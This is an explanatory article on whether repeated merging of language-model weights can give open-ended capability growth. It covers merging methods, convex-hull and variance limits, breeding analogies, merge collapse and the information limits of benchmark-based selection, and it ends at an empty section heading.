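# Can Repeated Model Merging Produce Open-Ended Capability Growth?

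## What repeated model merging is, and the claim that it lets models evolve

Model merging combines the weights of existing neural networks to make a new one, without training the result. In iterative merging, people merge a few models, test the resulting models, and use the best ones for another round of merging. This process resembles plant breeding, and since 2024 several groups have described it as a form of evolution. Some have suggested that language models could improve this way more or less by themselves.

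A language model is a large function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers that determine what the function computes. Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI that much merging work builds on, has roughly seven billion of them. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model text, measures how wrong its predictions are (the "loss"), and uses the gradient, which gives the direction that lowers the loss, to adjust every weight slightly. Developers first train on an enormous, general collection of text to produce a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific collection, such as worked maths problems or Japanese prose. It costs far less than the first stage, so a popular base model soon has many fine-tuned versions. Many of these are on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, which held over 500,000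 models when the Tokyo company Sakana AI (2024) announced its merging method.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining the parameters of several trained networks into one model with no additional training. Running the merged model takes no more compute than running one of its parents, whereas an ensemble, which runs every parent and pools the answers, takes as much as all of them together. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines merging more loosely, as using no additional training data and little or no optimization. This looser definition fits current practice better, because many merging methods test a large number of candidate blends and keep the one that scores best.

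### Why blending weights does not simply break the model

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a network that computes nonsense. This happens because the units in a hidden layer have no fixed order. If the units are reordered and their connections are adjusted to match, the network computes exactly what it did before. A network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L such arrangements. Two separately trained networks end up with unrelated arrangements, so averaging them mixes units that do different jobs.

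Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this, since each starts from the base model's arrangement and moves only a short way from it. Researchers say that such models lie in the same "loss basin": moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, one meets no stretch where the loss shoots up. Song and Zheng give a bound that puts the point in numbers. Under standard smoothness assumptions, for two trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂,

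loss(midpoint) − ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (c/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where c measures how sharply the loss surface can curve. The closer the parents, the less a merge can hurt. The inequality only caps the damage, though, and whether a merge improves on its parents is something one has to find out by testing.

### The merging operations

The plainest operation is weighted averaging. For two parents and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the merged weights are

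θ′ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

A toy network with three weights shows how averaging dilutes the changes made by fine-tuning. The base model is θ₀ = (1.0, 2.0, 0.5). Fine-tuning on maths moves it to θ₁ = (1.4, 2.0, 0.2), and fine-tuning on Japanese moves it to θ₂ = (1.0, 2.6, 0.6). With λ = 0.5, the merged model is (1.2, 2.3, 0.4). It keeps 0.2 of the 0.4 that maths fine-tuning added to the first weight, and 0.3 of the 0.6 that Japanese fine-tuning added to the second.

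Task-vector addition was designed with more control in mind. A task vector is what fine-tuning changed, τₖ = θₖ − θ₀, and one merges by adding scaled task vectors to the base:

θ′ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

In the toy case, τ₁ = (0.4, 0, −0.3) and τ₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.1). Setting both coefficients to ½ gives the plain average. Setting both to 1 gives (1.4, 2.6, 0.3), which keeps the first two changes at full strength. People have also used negative coefficients to weaken an unwanted behaviour such as toxic language.

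The third weight shows what goes wrong. Maths training pushed it down and Japanese training pushed it up, so the two changes partly cancel and the result suits neither. TIES, a widely used method, deals with such conflicts in three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the surviving changes and take the sign of the total as the agreed direction.
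3. Average only the changes that point in that direction, and add the result, suitably scaled, to the base.

Keeping the two largest changes in each toy vector removes none of them. For the third weight, the changes add up to −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the agreed direction is down and the method discards the Japanese model's +0.1. The merged model is (1.4, 2.6, 0.2).

DARE tries to reduce the same interference by setting each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplying the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the maths model's change of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8, so its expected value is still 0.4. This works because most of the small changes that fine-tuning makes are redundant. In practice, people apply DARE first and then combine the resulting vectors by addition or by TIES.

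SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, blends two weight vectors along an arc:

θ′ = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the vectors and α sets how far along the arc to go. The straight-line midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is only about 0.71. The SLERP midpoint is about (0.71, 0.71), whose length is 1, so it avoids the shrinkage caused by averaging vectors that point in different directions. SLERP merges two models at a time, and practitioners normally apply it layer by layer.

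Layer stacking, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged and puts whole layers from different models in a new order, for example the first twenty from one parent followed by the last twenty from another. Hobbyists call this "frankenmerging". *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI, 2024) treats it as a search for the best path through a set of layers. With 64 available layers, plus the option of skipping a step, there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths of 60 steps. The paper reduces this number by laying the layers out in a fixed order, repeating that sequence a few times, and searching only over which slots to include. Stacking is the only operation described here that can produce a model larger than its parents.

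### From a single merge to a loop

A model made by averaging has the same shape as its parents, so nothing stops anyone from merging it again. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, turn this into a general procedure. They write one round as

Mₜ₊₁ = Merge(S(Pₜ))

where Pₜ is the pool of models at round t, S is the rule that selects parents from it, and Merge is any of the weight-blending operations above. The new model Mₜ₊₁ goes back into the pool, and the rounds continue until a stopping criterion is met.

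Their own version starts with a handful of fine-tuned models, the seed models, and merges every pair using SLERP. It then scores all the models, both parents and offspring, on a few benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), Winogrande (common-sense reasoning) and TruthfulQA (resistance to popular falsehoods). The program selects the best k models, merges every pair of them, adds the offspring to the pool, scores them and selects the best k again. It stops when a round leaves the top k unchanged. In the plain version, another round would change nothing, because the blending coefficient is fixed and the same parents would produce the same offspring. Better blends of the seed models may well exist, but the program can't reach them from this point, which is called a local optimum.

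Hu and colleagues therefore added a variant that also merges the current best model with a distantly related one. They measure relatedness by "model kinship", the similarity between two models' task vectors, usually calculated with the ordinary correlation coefficient. Two models with a kinship near 1 have moved away from the base model in almost the same direction, so merging them changes little.

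They also introduced a measure for single merges called the merge gain, which is the merged model's average score minus the mean of its parents' average scores. It is easy to misread because it can be positive even when the merged model is worse than its better parent. For example, if two parents score 60 and 70 and the merged model scores 67, the merge gain is +2.

### Who has claimed what

Hu and colleagues use the strongest language. They call iterative merging a viable framework for evolving language models, and in their conclusion they say that, broadly, they are exploring "how models can achieve autonomous evolution through model merging". But in their list of limitations, they write that although model kinship improves merging, "it does not support sustained evolution". They name environmental feedback, reward models (which usually means models that score other models' outputs) and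 new architectures as possible remedies. They do not say how long evolution would have to continue to count as sustained, but their own statement that the method does not achieve it should carry more weight than the biological analogies in the same paper.

Akiba and colleagues claim that a machine can take over the design of merges. They describe the choice of parents and coefficients as having been a "black art" that relied on intuition. They instead used an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that generates many candidates, keeps the best and varies them. The candidates were mostly recipes for blending one small set of source models, so few merged models became parents in turn, although Sakana AI did carry one evolved blend into a further search by layer stacking. The company's stated aim was to build "the machinery to automatically generate foundation models", and it reported combined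 capabilities that had not existed before. A human still specified what each model should be good at.

The open-source community made its case for repeated merging mainly by doing it. After a free toolkit called mergekit made the standard operations available to anyone, hobbyists began merging models, uploading the results and merging those in turn. By early 2024, according to Akiba and colleagues, merged models dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. Crisostomi puts their share at roughly 30%. Hu and colleagues read the ranking as evidence that repeated merging often beats a single merge, but they complain that contributors mostly merge at random, which uses a lot of computing power and gives unstable results.

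Newer papers are similarly ambitious. *EvoGM* (2026) presents merging as a promising mechanism for "scalable and sustainable model improvement". *Darwin Family* (2026) has "training-free scaling" in its subtitle, but acknowledges that evolutionary merging cannot supply a skill that neither parent model has.

### Three claims of different strength

These statements run together three claims that need separate evidence.

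The weakest claim is that merging raises scores. Researchers can test it by comparing a merged model's benchmark score with its parents' scores, preferably the better parent's, for the reason just given about merge gain.

A stronger claim is that merging yields abilities no parent had. Whether it does depends largely on what counts as an ability. Crisostomi gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that can code in Japanese. The ability is new in the sense that neither parent had it, but it can also be seen as a combination of skills the parents already had. To test for more than recombination, one could look for problems that every parent fails and the merged model solves, then check whether the parents lacked the skill or merely failed to show it.

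The strongest claim is that repeated merging keeps producing new capabilities without limit. A merged model might outscore its parents, and even do something none of them could, in a process that stops improving after three rounds. A rising benchmark score cannot establish the strongest claim either, because a score on a fixed test cannot go above 100%. The phrase "autonomous evolution" suggests this claim to most readers, but the experiments presented with it mainly address the weakest claim, that a merged model can outscore its parents.

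### What "open-ended" means

Researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce the workings of living systems in software, call a process that can continue without limit "open-ended". *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) uses the term to describe how natural evolution has kept inventing for billions of years. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms run for a few days and then converge on a solution or get stuck, and even those designed to seek variety for its own sake eventually exhaust their search space. The paper attributes this to the problems people give them, since there are only so many interesting ways to walk or to cross a maze. Natural evolution keeps producing new problems along with new solutions. Trees, for example, evolved as a solution to one problem, and their existence made the giraffe's way of life possible.

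Soros and Stanley had earlier proposed four conditions that an evolutionary process must meet to be open-ended. Individuals must pass some non-trivial minimum test before they reproduce; new individuals must create new ways of passing it; individuals must decide for themselves how they interact with the world; and their potential size and complexity must have no upper bound. They offered the list as a working hypothesis, and Stanley has since relaxed the third condition. The loop of Hu and colleagues has a test for reproduction, since only the top k models are merged again, but it doesn't meet the other three conditions. Merged models don't change the benchmarks, a script selects which models to merge, and every descendant has exactly as many weights as the seed models. Layer stacking would remove the limit on size, but it wouldn't change the benchmarks.

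Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two things hold:

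- *Novelty.* For any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict lies further ahead.
- *Learnability.* For any T and any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history always helps.

A television showing random static fails on novelty because it stops being surprising once the observer has learned that it is static. A television that somebody keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels stays surprising, but it fails on learnability because past channels don't help predict the next one. Whether something passes both tests also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs would fail for a mouse, which could learn nothing from them, and for a sufficiently advanced alien, which would find nothing new in them.

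In merging, the artifacts are the successive merged models, and the natural observer is a researcher trying to predict what the next one can do. If the models in the pool grow so alike that round twenty shows nothing new since round ten, the process has stopped producing novelty, even if the average score is still rising slightly. Hughes and colleagues allow that a system can be open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month. A merging process could similarly be open-ended for five rounds and no longer. Stanley and colleagues also think of open-endedness as a matter of degree, so it is more useful to ask how far merging gets and what stops it. Open-ended capability growth also requires the artifacts to get better, whereas the formal definition requires only that they keep surprising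 an observer who keeps learning.

### No new training data and no environmental feedback

Hughes and colleagues argue that today's foundation models, the large general-purpose models from which others descend, are not open-ended for an observer able to model their training data, because a fixed dataset contains a fixed amount to learn. To keep discovering things, they think a system must make conjectures and test them against some source of evidence. Merging adds no data, but this doesn't prove that it must stall, because information can enter a merging process by two independent routes.

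Gradient training uses data to change a model's weights directly. Merging skips this step, so it cannot teach a model a fact that appeared after its parents were trained; Crisostomi notes that fine-tuning is still necessary for that. Merging can still use feedback through selection. When somebody scores a hundred merged models on maths problems and keeps ten, the answer key influences which weights are kept, even though no gradient is computed. Two methods that use no gradient training depend on such feedback throughout. Sakana AI's search ran for 100 to 150 generations and used scores on a Japanese maths training set to select models, and Hu and colleagues score every generation on their benchmarks.

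A process can also bring in new data without feedback, as when someone fine-tunes models on fresh text between merges but never tests any of them. A process with neither could only average whatever models were in the pool, with no test results to guide it. The open-source community had both, since its members selected models by leaderboard score and kept adding newly fine-tuned ones. A closed pool is one to which only merges of models already in it are added. The community's pool was never closed, so its progress could have come from the training as easily as from the merging.

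Hu and colleagues propose environmental feedback as a remedy, but they do not define the term. Their loop already runs on benchmark scores, so it is unclear what this feedback would add. The most sensible reading is that it means more than scores on a fixed test. A benchmark has the same questions in round fifty as in round one, however much the models have changed, whereas an environment in the sense of Stanley and colleagues changes as its inhabitants change and presents them with new problems.

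## Which new models recombination can reach

A merged model's weights are computed entirely from its parents' weights, either by a fixed rule or with some random choices. For plain averaging, the set of reachable models can be determined exactly, and repeating the averaging does not enlarge it.

### Averaging never leaves the convex hull

Take n seed models with weights θ₁, …, θₙ. Their convex hull is the set of all models of the form

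a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₙθₙ

where no coefficient is negative and the coefficients add up to 1. For two seeds the hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, prove that a single weighted average stays inside the hull. The extension to repeated merging is short. Suppose model A has coefficients aᵢ and model B has coefficients bᵢ. Averaging them with mixing weight λ gives

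λA + (1 − λ)B = Σ [λaᵢ + (1 − λ)bᵢ] θᵢ

The new coefficients are nonnegative and sum to λ + (1 − λ) = 1, so if two parents are in the hull, all their offspring are too. Since the seeds are in the hull, every descendant is also in it after any number of rounds.

The formula also lets us replace the rounds with a single weighted average of the seeds. For example, merging seeds 1 and 2 equally, then merging the result equally with seed 3, and then merging that equally with seed 1 gives coefficients of (½, ½, 0), (¼, ¼, ½) and finally (⅝, ⅛, ¼). Averaging the seeds once with the final coefficients gives the same model, apart from rounding errors. The rounds are a way to search for good coefficients when they aren't known in advance. A fixed 50:50 blend restricts this search, since after t rounds every coefficient is a multiple of 1/2ᵗ.

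Selection can shrink the region that recombination can reach. In the plain loop of Hu and colleagues, only the k best models become parents, and the score needed to get into the top k never falls as the pool grows, so a model that drops out never returns. Once none of the top k descends from a particular seed, the loop can no longer use anything from that seed.

### Sixty-four numbers against seven billion

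Practitioners often give each layer its own mixing coefficients. The proof then applies to each layer separately, so many rounds of layer-wise averaging still amount to one layer-wise average with well-chosen coefficients. Layer-wise averaging does reach models outside the whole-model hull, such as one with its first layer from seed 1 and its second from seed 2. With n seeds and L layers, a merge has (n − 1) × L free coefficients, because each layer's coefficients must add up to 1. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so merging three seeds gives 64 free coefficients, or about one for every 110 million weights. Merging ten seeds would give 288.

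Sixty-four directions may still be useful, since training found them. Crisostomi shows that, under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates the downhill gradient for its task, multiplied by a step size. Adding task vectors therefore resembles taking one step of joint training on all the tasks. Ordinary training would next compute a new gradient at the updated weights, whereas repeated merging only reweights the existing task vectors.

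### Operations that go further

SLERP multiplies the parents by two coefficients that add up to slightly more than 1, so its results fall outside the hull. They and all their descendants stay in the linear span of the seeds, which is the set of sums c₁θ₁ + … + cₙθₙ with any coefficients. For three seeds and 32 layers, the span has 96 free numbers, compared with 64 for the hull. In practice, the results are only slightly outside the hull, because models fine-tuned from one base have nearly parallel weight vectors. If the angle between two of them is 2°, the coefficients at the midpoint add up to about 1.00015.

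Scaling task vectors takes merges further outside the hull. In the toy network with three weights, adding both task vectors at full strength gives (1.4, 2.6, 0.3), which isn't on the line between the maths model and the Japanese model. The coefficients have no upper limit, so the region is unbounded. But it contains no new directions, and a model moved far enough along the existing ones leaves the basin in which it works. *Model Merging to Evolution* examines a related method, Model Swarms, which moves each model towards the best ones found so far and away from the worst. Moving away requires a negative coefficient, so three seeds can have descendants outside their triangle, but the paper proves by induction that these stay in the triangle's plane.

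TIES makes a separate decision for each weight, so one coefficient per parent can't describe the result. In the toy network, it changes the base by (0.4, 0.6, −0.3). The first number requires the whole maths task vector and the second requires the whole Japanese one, but adding both would make the third −0.2. *Model Merging to Evolution* lists TIES among methods that compute a weighted sum of the experts, but this example shows that it isn't one. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) describes it more accurately as applying a binary mask to individual weights. DARE applies a random mask. It can make 2ᵈ different vectors from a task vector with d non-zero entries, but each is the original with some entries set to zero and the rest enlarged.

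Extra rounds do enlarge the region with one kind of merging. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) presents M2N2, a method that picks a random split point in the list of weights, blends the parents in one proportion before that point and swaps the proportions after it. Offspring inherit their parents' split points and get a new one, so after t rounds a model can have up to 2ᵗ − 1 of them. If the blending were linear, the region would eventually grow into a box in which each weight can take any value between the lowest and the highest among the seeds. That box can have as many dimensions as the model has weights, although a search with random splits would visit very little of it.

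Layer stacking has no fixed bound. Three seeds with 32 layers each supply 96 layers, which can form 96ᵏ sequences of k layers, and k can be as large as the hardware permits. Most of these sequences would produce nonsense, and it takes experiments to find out whether the others have new abilities. A model with extra layers also can't be averaged with a normal one, because their weights no longer correspond.

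### Averaging uses up variation

Suppose a weight has variance V across a large pool of models, and the pool is replaced with the offspring of random pairs merged 50:50. If the parents' values are x and y, the offspring's value is ½(x + y), and since x and y are independent, its variance is ¼V + ¼V = ½V. The variance halves every generation, so after ten generations 1/1024 of it is left. Merging k parents at a time divides the variance by k each generation. The philosopher of biology Wimsatt noticed the same effect in models of group selection, where drawing every new group from one common pool removes variation faster than blending two parents does.

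A small pool can lose variation even faster. If three models form a triangle in weight space, averaging each pair gives the midpoints of its sides. These midpoints form a triangle with sides half as long and a quarter of the variance. Real loops often lose variation more slowly because they keep good parents in the pool, and some deliberately pair distant models.

Losing variance matters because merging has little effect when the parents are similar. The smoothness bound from Song and Zheng caps the damage from averaging at a fixed multiple of the squared distance between the parents, and the same assumption caps the benefit at the same amount. This benefit is the counterpart of merge gain, measured in loss instead of benchmark scores. The squared distance between two random models in the pool is on average twice the pool's total variance, so the average caps on damage and benefit halve with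 every generation, as the variance does.

### Blending and discrete inheritance

Darwin's theory faced the same problem, because he believed that offspring are a blend of their parents. In an 1867 review of *The Origin of Species*, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin considered a rare animal born with twice the usual chance of surviving. Its offspring would on the whole be halfway between it and the average animal, their offspring would be closer still to the average, and after a few generations the advantage would be negligible. Jenkin thought that if all the descendants instead inherited the full advantage, they would soon replace the old species. *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018), following the statistician Ronald Fisher, explains that blending halves the variance in every generation when mating is random. Selection then soon has little variation left to act on, unless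 new variation arises at an enormous rate.

Genes come in discrete variants, which parents pass on whole. If two variants have frequencies p and q, a large population that mates at random contains the three possible genotypes in the proportions p² : 2pq : q², and inheritance alone does not change these proportions. Some variants are lost because they happen not to get passed on, but in a population of N individuals this takes about 1.4N generations to halve the variance. For a million animals that is 1.4 million generations, whereas blending inheritance would halve the variance in one.

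Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, calculated how far selection can take a population that has only its existing variation to work with. Let N be the effective number of breeding individuals and g the gain in the first generation. Chance removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the variation in each generation. If selection is weak and the effects of the genes simply add up, the gains shrink at the same rate, and their total is

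g [1 + (1 − 1/2N) + (1 − 1/2N)² + …] = 2N · g

A herd with an effective size of 20 can thus improve by 40 times its first-generation gain. Strong selection or rare recessive variants can raise the multiple, but a limit remains. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait* compares a range of breeding experiments with Robertson's prediction for the first 50 generations, and the results are slightly lower than predicted.

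Under blending, each gain would be half the previous one, so the total would be 2g, where g is the first gain, however large the population. If gains shrink with the standard deviation instead of the variance, the total is about 3.4g. These figures don't forecast the results of a merging run, because a benchmark score isn't a sum of separate effects of individual weights. But they suggest that a loop based on averaging should level off within a few rounds, while one that passes on discrete parts could continue for much longer.

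Starting from few founders also limits what recombination can reach. A breeding pair carries four copies of each gene, so a useful variant that makes up 5% of the copies in the population is missing from both parents 81% of the time. Robertson finds that restarting from one pair cuts the possible advance from such a variant to 14% of its former value. James, in *Founder effect and response to artificial selection*, shows that under weak selection the total gain of a line started from a small sample is still 2N times its first gain, so the loss appears as a smaller first gain. Picking three seeds from thousands of fine-tuned models carries a similar risk of leaving out something useful.

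### What the hull does not rule out

Animal breeding also provides the best argument for recombination. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* cites a review of experiments on mice and fruit flies, which suggested that selection typically keeps working for 20 to 30 generations. By then, the lines bred for high and low values differ by 15 to 30 times the starting population's genetic standard deviation. No animal in that population was close to either extreme. Much of the response came from combining existing variants in ways that would practically never have occurred by chance. New mutations also contributed, and *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations* cites evidence that breeders can't ignore them.

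Merging can also combine discrete parts, such as whole layers. If each of the 32 layers comes from one of three seeds, there are 3³² possible models, or about 1.9 quadrillion. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

A second argument is that the hull limits a model's weights, but people care about its behaviour, which isn't linear in the weights. Suppose a network has two layers of one weight each, so it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Parent A has the weights (2, 0) and parent B has (0, 2), so both always output zero. Their average is (1, 1), which reproduces its input exactly. Taking the first layer from A and the second from B gives (2, 2), which multiplies the input by four. Neither parent can do either, even though the average lies in the middle of the hull. However, these parents are very far apart relative to the size of their weights, and the smoothness bound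 leaves less room for new behaviour when the parents are close together. How often merging produces such behaviour in language models is an empirical question.

A fixed test has a best score that models in the hull can attain. A test of 1,000 questions has only 1,001 possible scores, so a search that accepts only higher scores can accept at most 1,000 improvements. A continuous measure such as the loss also has a best value in the hull, because the hull is closed and bounded, but this would not be guaranteed if task vectors could be scaled without limit.

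None of this rules out novelty, since two models with the same score can differ in ways the test doesn't measure. The argument that merging has a ceiling because it can reach only a finite number of models would also apply to gradient training. Computers store weights with limited precision, so any network of fixed size has a finite number of possible settings. The more serious limits on merging are that it searches so few directions and that averaging keeps shrinking the region it searches.

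### Why merging needs a shared base, and when it fails anyway

A large hull is of no use if the models inside it don't work. Models fine-tuned from one base usually share a loss basin, a property that researchers call linear mode connectivity. They measure any rise in loss on the straight line between two models as the loss barrier:

barrier = (highest loss on the line) − (loss of the worse endpoint)

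Networks trained separately usually have a high loss barrier on the straight line between them. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which a curved path of low loss connects such networks, but averaging gives a point on the straight line, so the curve doesn't help. Reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's before averaging can help, and Crisostomi gives an algorithm that aligns several networks at once. For large language models, choosing parents with the same base model is much simpler.

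Models fine-tuned from the same base can still merge badly. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate version of each of several base models on each of eight language-understanding tasks, then merged each base's eight versions using five methods. When they averaged the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy on WNLI, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. They call such failures merging collapse. The task had a highly significant effect on the size of the loss, but the merging method did not.

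Their explanation concerns hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer computes from an input. Let Δ be the largest typical distance between two parents' hidden states for the same inputs. A merged model can't be close to both of those parents. It must be at least Δ/2 away from one of them, so its worst squared distance from a parent is at least Δ²/4. They also prove that some weighted average keeps this worst squared distance down to

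d / (2(d + 1)) · Δ²

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. For large d this is just under Δ²/2. (The paper's introduction presents this figure as a minimum, but the theorem makes it an upper limit on what the best average needs.) The second result assumes that hidden states change linearly along the line between models, which is a much stronger condition than a low loss barrier. Both results also concern how faithfully a merge can preserve its parents. A model that differs from its parents may still be good.

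Adding more seeds enlarges the hull, but it doesn't reliably help. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, consider n models whose weights have variance σ² and correlation ρ with one another. The variance of their equal average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

which levels off at σ²ρ, so each additional model changes less. They tested this with versions of a small model made by LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices. GENOME, an evolutionary merging method, scored 11.8 on a mathematics benchmark with two of these models, 15.8 with four and 15.4 with ten. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, however, Model Swarms was still improving at ten. The formula describes weights, and the step from there to accuracy rests on experiments like these. *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (2025) blames "rank collapse", in which the merged change acts along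 fewer independent directions. Its remedy improves results by more than 10% in many settings, yet performance still declines as the number of merged models grows.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, connect failure to the same variance that repeated averaging uses up. For each weight, they take the average of the squared changes and subtract the square of the average change. The result measures what averaging removes, and it equals the variance across the parents. In the toy network the third weight changes by −0.3 and +0.1, so the calculation gives 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. They call this variance the interference I, and estimate the disturbance from a merge of K models as

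c · √(I/K)

where c is the factor by which they scale the averaged change. Among 22 merges, seven ended up far below the base model. A threshold on the score flagged five of those seven and none of the 15 harmless ones. They then predicted the outcomes of 14 further merges before testing them and got 12 right.

This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found that measures of conflict between weights barely correlate with collapse. But their four measures are all ratios or angles, which ignore the size of the changes, while the score of Lee and colleagues depends on it. The two groups also define failure differently. Cao and colleagues compare a merge with its specialised parents, and Lee and colleagues compare it with the base. Both found that counting opposite signs is a poor guide to failure. Lee and colleagues even found that the counts correlate with failure in the wrong direction,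 which is a problem for the sign rule in TIES.

Lee and colleagues also propose a repair called PRISM. It averages the task vectors, then shrinks every change in a layer by an amount that depends on the layer's interference, setting the smallest changes to zero. On GSM8K, a maths specialist and a coding specialist scored 84.4% and 81.8%, their plain merge scored 22.0%, and PRISM raised this to 81.4%. Across the bad merges that PRISM flagged, however, its results were within measurement noise of the base model's, so much of the repair seems to consist of undoing the merge.

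Their last experiment shows why better seed models don't necessarily produce better merges. They trained one copy of a base model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate (the size of the training steps), the pair's score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text. Further training at a higher rate made each model better in its own field but pushed the pair's score past the threshold, and averaging the two models then gave one far worse than the base.

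## What selection by test scores adds

The seed models determine which merges are possible, but a test supplied by a person usually determines which merges are kept. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini et al., 2025) treats evolutionary merging as black-box optimization. An algorithm proposes mixing coefficients, and the software builds the merged model, scores it on questions with known answers and returns the score to the algorithm. Goddard (2024), in *Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit*, tells users to begin by deciding what to optimize. In his example, he scores merges of three models on multiple-choice questions about the arrangement of objects and on whether they end their answers properly in a common prompt format. He added the second task because merged models often follow no particular format.

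The answer key brings in outside information, as it would in training, but much less of it reaches the weights.

### How much a score can convey

One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a program makes N merged models without consulting the test's answer key, then uses the key to pick one. Anyone who has the N models can reproduce the result from the chosen model's number alone, so the choice conveys at most log₂ N bits about the key. For 1,000 models, that is just under 10 bits. Keeping ten models out of 100 conveys at most 44 bits.

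A search that adapts after every score can gain more information. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so there are 1,320 possible scores, and one evaluation conveys at most log₂ 1,320 ≈ 10.4 bits. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) makes the same kind of estimate for competition leaderboards. A thousand evaluations convey at most about 10,400 bits (1.3 kilobytes), or roughly 200 words of plain text. The real figure is lower because scores cluster. If every candidate gets between 400 and 460 questions right, each score conveys less than 6 bits.

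This is plenty for choosing a mixture. Merging three seeds layer by layer leaves 64 free coefficients in a 32-layer model, and setting each to one of 16 levels takes only 256 bits. Adding new knowledge to a model can require far more. A list of 1,000 random ten-digit phone numbers, for example, contains about 33,000 bits. Selection couldn't teach a model even one of these numbers, because some candidate would first have to produce it by chance, and a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. Until then, every candidate scores zero, so the scores can't guide selection. Gradient training avoids this problem because it uses the correct number to calculate how to change each weight.

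The bit count limits how much information the answer key contributes, but a few bits can still improve a model a lot. Choosing between a model that is good at maths and one that isn't takes a single bit, and the chosen model already has everything it learned from its maths training in its weights.

Selection achieves more when the candidates differ more. If their abilities follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Random pairwise averaging halves the variance every generation, so after four generations the standard deviation is a quarter of what it was. Picking the best of 1,000 then gains only 0.8 of the original standard deviation, about half of what picking the best of ten gained at the start.

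A fixed test also contains a fixed amount of information. The answer key to 1,000 four-option questions holds at most 2,000 bits, however many rounds of selection use it. Systems that generate new tasks can raise this limit by adding questions. All these limits assume that the seeds contain no information about the key, which is false if test questions have leaked into their training data.

### Selection also rewards luck

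A score reflects luck with the particular questions as well as skill. Suppose 1,000 models would each get 40% of questions right in the long run, and their errors are independent. On a test of 1,000 questions, the luckiest will score about 45%. If 175 such models take a test of 20 questions, the luckiest will score about 70%. Merges of the same parents tend to fail on the same questions, so luck raises the top score less in a real search.

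Combining candidates that scored well by chance can inflate the test score more than picking the best one, as Blum and Hardt show with an attack on a competition leaderboard. An entrant submits random yes-or-no guesses for 12,000 items, of which only 4,000 count towards the public score. The entrant keeps the submissions that score better than chance and takes a majority vote among them on each item. Each of these submissions matches slightly more than half of the scored answers, and the vote adds up the small advantages. With k submissions and n scored items, the vote inflates the public score by an amount that grows like √(k/n). Picking the single best of k fixed guesses would inflate it by only about √(log k / n). On the other 8,000 items, the final submission is no better than chance.

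Iterative merging also selects by score and then combines the winners. But averaging weights differs from voting, and merged models have real skills, so the attack shows what can go wrong but not how severe the problem will be. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on the contest site Kaggle. They found little overfitting, and the public scores were generally within normal statistical error.

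Their proposed safeguard is to publish a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) argues that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 this way takes about a million test items, and that entrants can get around the safeguard by opening a new account for each submission. It acknowledges that the method may work better in practice than the guarantee suggests. A merging loop could likewise accept offspring only when they are better by a clear margin. Hu and colleagues' loop requires no such margin, so a model can enter the top k by getting one more question right.

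Researchers usually guard against this by testing the final model on fresh questions, and the software from Minut and colleagues includes a step for doing so. This gives a fair estimate of how good the final model is, but it doesn't correct a search that has already picked the wrong parents because of lucky scores over ten rounds.

### What a thousand evaluations cost

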